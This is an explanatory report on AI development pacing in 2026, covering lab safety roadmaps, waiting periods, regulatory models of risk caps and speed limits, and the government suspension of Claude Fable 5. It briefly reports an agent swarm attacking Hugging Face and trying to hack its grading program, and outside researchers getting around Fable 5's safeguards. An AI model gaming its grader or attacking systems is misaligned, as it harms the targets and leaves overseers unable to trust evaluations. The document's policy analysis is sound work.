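Anthropic describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". It will grade itself on them publicly, and it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. It has met some goals, moved one and dropped another. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026.

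Another goal, the first phase of some ambitious security research, was due on 15 May 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted to use the resources for a different goal. The same day, it decided against a new goal on data retention (the records it keeps of how people use its models), explaining that it was starting a major project on the subject and did not think a separate date would help. For one goal, Anthropic had promised only that within six weeks it would either publish a successor or announce that there would be none.

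These dates still have some value because outsiders can see which goals slipped and read the company's explanation. But if Anthropic misses a date after moving people to another safety goal, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the move was sensible or whether Anthropic would have missed the date anyway. The dates apply only to safety work, and missing one does not oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

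### A threshold met in advance

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that there are two ways to meet it. A single model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says is not close to happening. Alternatively, AI could help double the pace of research progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate.

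Anthropic can count a doubling that it observes or expects, and it relied on what it expected from future models. Counting expected doublings makes sense for a safety threshold because, by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research responsible has already happened. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after the event. But outsiders have to trust the forecast, because the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much faster it expects progress to become, and Anthropic's redactions kept its forecasts out of an outside assessment.

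Precise numbers have also failed to settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that the figures in the unredacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's own later estimate for well-specified tasks was also about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

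The original promise would have required Anthropic to stop at such a threshold if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the current policy, it plans to do more security research, log all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings. Version 3.0 sets no deadlines for the first three. It also contains tougher standards, such as requiring a strong argument that stolen weights would not help even a leading state to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends these standards to the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone.

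### Amodei's two essays and the January review

By then Amodei had called for slower progress. In his September essay he gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

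Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where this raised legal problems. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. Amodei calls this "pacing" and does not mean a halt to training.

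*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. Mathur adds that companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block training, internal use, or commercial release.

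Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

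The January date is therefore a scheduled review, and training stays on hold by default until Anthropic is satisfied. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A separate hold on the general release of new frontier models has no set date and will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic can end both holds whenever it likes, which it could not do with the government-ordered suspension of its Claude Fable 5 model earlier in the year.

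### How a waiting period slows the loop

Under the most unusual of the new measures, Anthropic's researchers must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

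A company that uses each new model to speed up its research finishes the next model sooner. A waiting period just after training interrupts this loop by delaying the new model's use in research. During the wait, people and older models continue the research at their previous pace.

The wait therefore delays the next model by less than the full length of the wait. If each new model makes research *r* times as fast as the previous model did, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days, as long as the older model could not have finished the research within the wait. For example, if each model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays the next one by seven days.

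A hypothetical example with four successive models shows how the delays add up. A company finishes model 1 on day 0. Building model 2 would take 240 days with the tools it already had, or 120 with model 1's help. Each later model halves the time again. These speed-ups are deliberately extreme.

| Waiting period | Model 2 finished | Model 3 finished | Model 4 finished | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
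| None | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 | None |
| 14 days | Day 127 | Day 194 | Day 231 | 21 days |
| 60 days | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 300 | 90 days |
| 90 days | Day 165 | Day 270 | Day 330 | 120 days |

With a 60-day wait, for example, the researchers use their old tools for the first 60 days and complete a quarter of the work on model 2. They then use model 1 to do the rest in 90 days, so they finish on day 150 instead of day 120.

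The 90-day wait slows the loop, but the company still finishes a more capable model before the time for studying the previous one is over. It finishes model 3 on day 270 and may not use it for research until day 360, but it finishes model 4 on day 330 with the help of model 2. An agency that wanted to prevent this would also have to limit how soon a company could train another model.

Without any wait, the gaps between models in this example would keep halving, to 15 days and then to seven and a half, so an unlimited number of models would fit before day 240. No real company could do this, if only because training takes time, but the example shows why a short wait might matter later even if it hardly matters now. The 14-day rule adds seven days both to the 120-day gap between the first two models and to the 30-day gap between the last two. It also prevents any model from speeding up capabilities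 research within two weeks of its training.

Anthropic's speed-up from one model to the next is probably much smaller than METR's estimate of a doubling, which compares Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Several models came out in between, and METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If each model makes research 25% faster than its predecessor did, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than three days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 18 days.

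The other purpose of a wait is to let people study the new model before it helps build the next. Fourteen days is short for this. Anthropic gives outside reviewers of its Risk Reports 30 days, and METR's study of how fast research was accelerating at the company took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. Both tasks are larger than testing one model, so two weeks may be enough for a narrower check. But the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone look better suited to an independent check. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

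The exemption for safety work could also weaken the rule. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models practise) to make its models better aligned, but such improvements can also make a model more capable. At present, Anthropic decides whether each project counts as safety work.

### OpenAI's pauses and its rising limits

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, published in September. Both pauses have a known length, so people can at least compare them with the time the safety work needed.

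The pause in September was broader and had no end date. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition suits the purpose of a pause better than a fixed two weeks, but it depends entirely on OpenAI's own confidence. OpenAI wrote in a November statement that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it did not describe the safeguards or say whether training had resumed.

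OpenAI complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It therefore proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would concentrate on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

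OpenAI's proposal has a stricter default than Anthropic's current policy, because a developer that cannot demonstrate its safeguards has to stay below the next threshold. In Finke's terms, the safeguards are a relaxation condition. But Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI proposed no figure for any threshold, no timetable and no body to enforce the limits. OpenAI also did not commit to respecting the limits if other companies refused to.

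It did suggest measuring capability by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text, and its perplexity is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually follow. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). If a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. A model that guessed at random among four words each time would get the same score.

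Perplexity is easy to calculate, and companies could compare their scores if they all used the same text and divided it into words in the same way. The text would have to be secret, because a developer could lower its model's score by training on that text. More seriously, perplexity shares the weakness that Ball found in compute thresholds, because further training can make a model much better at reasoning or hacking without improving its score. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which helps, but the difficult judgments would then depend on those evaluations. Perplexity alone also cannot measure how far a model is ahead of people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

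### Who checks the company's clock

Outsiders can do little to confirm that these pauses happened as described. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for its training run, and that nobody outside will see the run begin. The blog also finds no sign that anyone checks the 14-day wait. It does concede that Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, which is evidence for the delay because a false statement there could have legal consequences.

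Amodei accepts that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His answer is the embedded evaluators, and he wants the law to require outside checks. The evaluators have already produced evidence that Anthropic might have preferred not to publish, including METR's view that the public version of the August report understated how fast progress had become. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz also reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

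The 14-day wait should be among the easier commitments to check. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats. If Anthropic carries out this plan, an evaluator could use the logs to see which projects used a new model during its first two weeks. The evaluator would still have to judge whether a project that Anthropic labelled as safety work deserved the exemption.

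A longer delay would be a harder test, since it could cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal of money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors, which should help the board resist commercial pressure. However, the trust can be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a few months, founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trust.

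Mowshowitz doubts that a law would solve the problem by itself. He supports compulsory risk assessments but cannot see how to write a requirement that a company determined to evade it could not easily satisfy on paper. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei has much to say about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can extend a 90-day wait without limit could turn it into a ban, so it would be sensible to add a maximum extension or a right of appeal.

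### Rivals and newcomers

A company that waits alone loses ground to companies that do not. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's voluntary wait is short partly because of this competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out any unilateral pacing beyond the embedded evaluators. The later essay went somewhat further, with a six-week delay and a 14-day wait, but left the longer wait to Congress.

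A law would cover Anthropic's American rivals but not Chinese companies. Amodei puts American models 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the invented example, a 90-day wait leads to a four-month delay over three generations of models, which would use up much of that lead. With the more modest speed-up of 25% per model, the delay is 54 days. The lead could absorb this for a while, but the delay grows with every generation unless Chinese developers adopt a similar rule. Amodei would use export controls on chips to protect the lead. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to slow China down, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

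Critics also suspect that the rules would protect the leading companies. Le Pogam argues that these companies could afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules themselves. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for government tests and embedded evaluators far more easily than a newcomer can. Amodei replies that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small ones would be exempt.

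The waiting period might even help newcomers. A company well behind the frontier could use each new model in its research immediately, while the leaders had to wait. It would lose this advantage as it caught up, and would then face the fixed costs of testing and evaluation with less money than the leaders. A legislature worried about this could fund the evaluators through a levy on revenue, so that the largest companies bore most of the cost.

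Some critics think Anthropic's private lobbying is a better guide to its intentions than the essay. In October, a draft bill that it had been showing to Congress leaked. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This is much narrower than the power to block training that Amodei proposed six weeks later. A law does not seem close. President Trump had dismissed the September essay, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and Tech Trenches found no sponsor or bill text for the speed limit.

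Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, objects to the whole approach. He told AFP (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026) that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement at all, and that only political action would slow the industry down. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that he and other protesters want governments to ban recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would be narrower than Sanders's ban on superintelligence, but much stricter than a waiting period.

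Amodei partly agrees with them. He calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, dangerous and ill-advised for any company. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making such self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. If so, Anthropic will find its 14-day wait harder to keep as its models improve and contribute more to research.

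## A model of whether a risk limit and a deadline can both be kept

A government that wants to slow AI development might promise both to keep the chance of a catastrophe in any month below a fixed limit and to keep the delay short enough that a rival country does not take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when a regulator can keep both promises. The regulator has to make them before anyone knows how much safer a month of safety research makes AI. If research is productive, a short delay is enough, but if it is not, meeting the same limit could take years.

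### Four ways to slow the frontier

The monthly limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that published a grim forecast of AI development in 2025. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. That plan began with international coordination. In August the group's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the United States could adopt alone.

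The simplest arrangement is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with companies using all their compute to run existing models for customers. Alternatively, a rule could require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would publish nearly everything they did with the 25%. A company that used that 25% to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

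Another option is a lag, which would let companies use an AI model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. The last option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government might limit that chance to 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project considers the cap the best of the four if a government runs it well, because it slows companies only when slowing makes them safer. But the assessments would be subjective, so companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The group also admits that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

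To illustrate the cap, the group considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every intellectual task. It supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The cap might reduce that chance to about 40%. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan builds a numerical scenario from these judgments.

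### Hazard, safety knowledge and productivity

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazards over a period add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a total of 1.386.

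In Gan's model, the hazard has two sources. Running a model is dangerous for as long as people run it, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each unit of added capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of the current model and every later one. If a company develops the same models more slowly, it takes the same risks in training them and spends longer running each one. Delay therefore helps mainly because researchers learn more about safety in the meantime.

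Productivity is the amount of safety knowledge that a given research effort produces. No one has measured it, so Gan infers a value from the AI Futures Project's example by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This requires each month of research at the usual level, 5% of compute, to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Productivity is expressed relative to this fitted value, so 0.5 means that research produces knowledge half as fast.

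### Seventeen months of research in thirty

The scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the cap.

At the fitted productivity, one halving takes 2.9 months if the lab devotes all its compute to safety. This is 20 times the usual share of compute, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast. The 5.8 halvings take about 17.2 months. Normal development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months.

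Research time is inversely proportional to productivity, so at half the fitted value the research takes 34.4 months, which is too long. The lowest productivity that could work is 17.2/30, or about 0.57 of the fitted value. If the regulator cannot rule out a lower value, it cannot guarantee that it will keep both promises, however it schedules the work. It would have to loosen the cap, extend the deadline or find a less dangerous way to build the final model.

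Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation assumes the lab can spend all its compute on safety research for 30 months, which would leave none for developing the final model.

### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan proposes a policy that leaves room for development. The lab spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late.

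As its compute grows, the lab can keep developing new models at the original pace with a smaller share of the total. Suppose it starts with 100 units of compute and would normally spend 50 on capability research. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a year later the lab has 400 units. The same 50 units are now 12.5% of the total, and the lab can spend the other 87.5% on safety.

This policy meets both the risk limit and the deadline if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It needs more than 0.57 partly because development uses some compute. Training stronger models also doubles the hazard just before the end, so the lab must halve it once more. Gan has neither found a policy that works between 0.57 and 0.69 nor shown that none exists.

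At the fitted research productivity, the policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At a lower productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance. Full speed would also be more dangerous at that productivity, so comparing 8% with 75% probably understates the policy's benefit.

Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates the loss at 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The percentage is low because compute and models improve so fast that most of the five-year value comes near the end. The loss is still about 1.8 times what customers would have received in the first two years at full speed. If normal development took 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43% of the five-year value.

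Better evidence about productivity would greatly reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the lab could learn for only 7.5 months. During the replay it could then give 39% of its compute to customers, 40% to safety and 21% to capability research. This would reduce five-year value by 4.1%, but the risk at the fitted productivity would be 8% instead of 2%.

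The model assumes that compute grows 32-fold over the 30 months, which is hard to reconcile with the lab having no customers. Investors or the government would have to pay for the growth. If compute did not grow during the learning year and then grew as planned, capability research would again take half of the compute. The policy would then need a productivity of about 0.78, according to Gan's formulas.

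### One monthly cap, very different total risks

A monthly cap does little to limit the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.476, which corresponds to a 77% chance of catastrophe. A lab could therefore keep to both the risk limit and the deadline and still take slightly more risk than it would have at full speed.

The total hazard depends on how the lab meets the cap. Gan simulates a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows just enough to stay within it and moves the spare research compute to safety. At the fitted productivity, this lab finishes within the deadline, but it spends many months at or near the cap and has a 64.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The lab that first spends a year learning meets the same cap and deadline with a 2% chance of catastrophe. Gan also suggests limiting the total hazard, which would address this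 problem directly but would conflict with the deadline in the same way.

The next table shows how far each rule reduces the 75% risk when Gan adjusts it to use exactly a year of delay.

| Rule | Change in risk at the fitted productivity | Change at half the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 points | −34.7 points |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 points | −35.0 points |
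| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 points | −8.2 points |
| Monthly cap, slowing only when necessary | −10.5 points | +20.8 points |
| Lag on the models used for research | −6.8 points | +6.4 points |

Minimum shares do well here because they produce safety knowledge early, and the scenario assumes that early knowledge protects every later model. The AI Futures Project instead expects extra time to be more useful later, when smarter AI can help with the research, and criticises fixed shares for adding most of that time while models are still weak. In Gan's model, if safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period, the cap would cut the risk slightly more than the minimum shares would, by 65.0 points compared with 63.2.

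The rules also differ in what happens if research is less productive than expected. Under fixed shares, development finishes on the same date but at higher risk, while under a cap, the monthly hazard stays within the limit but development takes longer. At half the fitted productivity, the lab that slows only when necessary would be almost 33 months late instead of 12. Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether a treaty should end on a fixed date or only once AI is safe.

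Slowing down can increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise it by 5.4 points, because people would spend longer running dangerous models.

### Pausing early or late

Pausing for a month reduces total hazard by roughly *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the month's hazard from the current model. At the start of the scenario, with safety research at its usual level, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks as development continues, and after month 15.9 a pause increases total hazard, because by then the current model is dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent.

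The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours a later pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today will die without a great medical advance, so he argues that even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

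Some of the disagreement is about aims. Bostrom asks what is best for people who already exist, some of whom will die during each year of waiting. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk. His conclusion is therefore of limited use to a regulator that has promised to keep risk below a cap.

But there is also a reason to wait that doesn't depend on whose interests count. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and methods developed on weak models might not work on strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause. If research productivity triples over the period, the best starting date does not change. If half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best date moves to month 2.1, but the benefit of waiting until then is negligible. With both changes, the best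 date moves to month 9.2, and the pause reduces the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

That is a small gain for waiting nine months, but losing knowledge has a much larger effect on whether the joint promise can be kept. If half the knowledge is lost, learning first works only with a productivity of at least about 1.07, which is above the fitted value. Amodei's argument that researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023 suggests that such losses are realistic.

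A cap also restricts when a pause can begin, because a pause cannot undo an earlier breach. With both changes in place, no 12-month pause meets the scenario's cap. If the cap were about three times looser, the pause would have to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8, which would give the regulator about ten weeks to recognise the right moment and act. A pause that began sooner would not produce enough lasting knowledge, and the lab would already have broken the cap if the pause began any later.

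### Guesses, rivals and promises

The scenario's inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as an example and said it was highly uncertain. Others think the danger is much smaller. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10% for this kind of outcome. Gan reran the scenario with a full-speed risk as low as 5%. The required productivities stayed at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because the cap fell in proportion, to 0.0018 a month.

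A regulator might well keep the original cap instead. With a full-speed risk of 5%, the final model's hazard without safety knowledge would be only about twice that cap. Halving the hazard once would nearly be enough, and the lab could do that in a little over three months. The conflict between the two promises is therefore severe only if AI is very dangerous or the cap is very strict. The figure of 0.57 is an illustration, and a regulator should not use it as a test. The underlying inequality is more useful because it shows what researchers would have to measure.

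Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and reports checking all its output. Readers can verify the main example by hand, but the simulated risks still need an independent check.

The model represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month deadline. A real rival might invest more when it saw the leader pause. But the AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so an American pause would slow China too. Spending the first year learning uses the entire allowance. Every later AI model then arrives as late as the deadline permits, so a single failed training run would make the leader miss the deadline.

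The model also assumes that the regulator keeps its word and the lab obeys. Learning first would make both much harder, because customers would lose their services in the first year, when the existing model's hazard was only about 0.2% a month and the benefits were still far off. The AI Futures Project itself expects that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

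### A speed limit that a regulator would still want to keep

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), studies what kind of rule a regulator would have no reason to abandon. In its model, people learn about a technology both by using more of it and by waiting. Expanding its use is risky because nobody can reverse the expansion, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares relatively less about the harm or more about the gains than society does.

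The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets the highest level the technology may reach, and revises it as evidence arrives. The company may stay below this limit without penalty but may not exceed it. To choose the limit, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a technology brings society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous. The company receives the whole gain but bears only 2 of the loss. Society would want to stop once the chance of danger passed 50%, but the company would continue until it passed 83%. If the company slows down voluntarily, it probably has evidence that would have worried the regulator even more, so the regulator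 can safely let it go below the limit. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen.

A regulator may announce a strict rule and later no longer want to enforce it, perhaps because the technology has already spread. A company that expects this can change its behaviour to obtain a weaker rule. The paper's other result is that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, only one of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee avoids this problem, the adaptive speed limit. At every date, it is the rule the regulator would choose if it started again.

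A regulator in Gan's scenario lacks this protection. If it learned after a year that productivity was only half the fitted value, it would have to break one of its promises, and companies would lobby over which one. An adaptive limit avoids the problem by promising neither a maximum risk nor a finishing date. Such a limit is easier to keep but gives the public and the companies less to rely on. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, whose progress could force the regulator to raise the limit before it had learned enough.

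Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide it and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful models, which haven't caused significant harm. Their proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. After an election, a new government might care more about growth and raise the limit, and companies could plan for that. Outsiders would find the change in aims hard to detect, because the government could present the higher limit as a response to new evidence.

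## The 2026 suspension and restoration of Claude Fable 5

The regulators in these models announce a limit before they enforce it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department did the reverse. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the department issued an order that led the company to take the model offline worldwide. Officials and the company then worked out the conditions for restoring it.

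Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

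### Offline for eighteen days

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, anywhere in the world. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

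The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration also claimed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Access came back in stages:

| Date | Decision | Who could then use the models |
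|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both versions | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce drops the requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5: the listed organisations; Fable 5: no customers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both versions | No immediate change for the public |
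| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public worldwide; Mythos 5: selected organisations |

The controls lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 returned first although it had fewer safeguards, probably because the department could choose who used it. Its return was provisional, as Lutnick kept the right in his letter of 26 June to change the list of organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

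### The evidence for bringing it back

Anthropic's technical case for restoring Fable 5 rested on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company trained it to block the technique described in Amazon's report and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

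This evidence does not support the suspension very well. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, reached the same favourable verdict on both. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the results in Amazon's report. If these findings are right, the public was in little more danger on 12 June than on 1 July. But if the government had good reason to be alarmed, a fix for one technique was a weak reason to restore the model worldwide, since Anthropic expects people to find others.

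Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. More than 80 cybersecurity executives supported the company in an open letter that called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The government's side is harder to assess. When Mythos 5 returned, Axios reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

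Anthropic's conduct may have mattered as much as the classifier. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments from the company: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. These commitments have less to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to use, and would make sense if officials mainly wanted a more cooperative company.

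### An export control on a conversation

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. For authority, he cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a separate regulation that allows it to require a licence where exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

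Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the powers novel. The firm's lawyers know of no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department also advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its drafters thought the department had none.

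The argument depends on whether a company "releases" a model when it lets somebody use it. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign developer can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this reply weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can, with difficulty, work out the source code from it.

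A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule. So an official who expects to lift an order within weeks has less reason to worry about a doubtful legal basis than one who wants the order to last.

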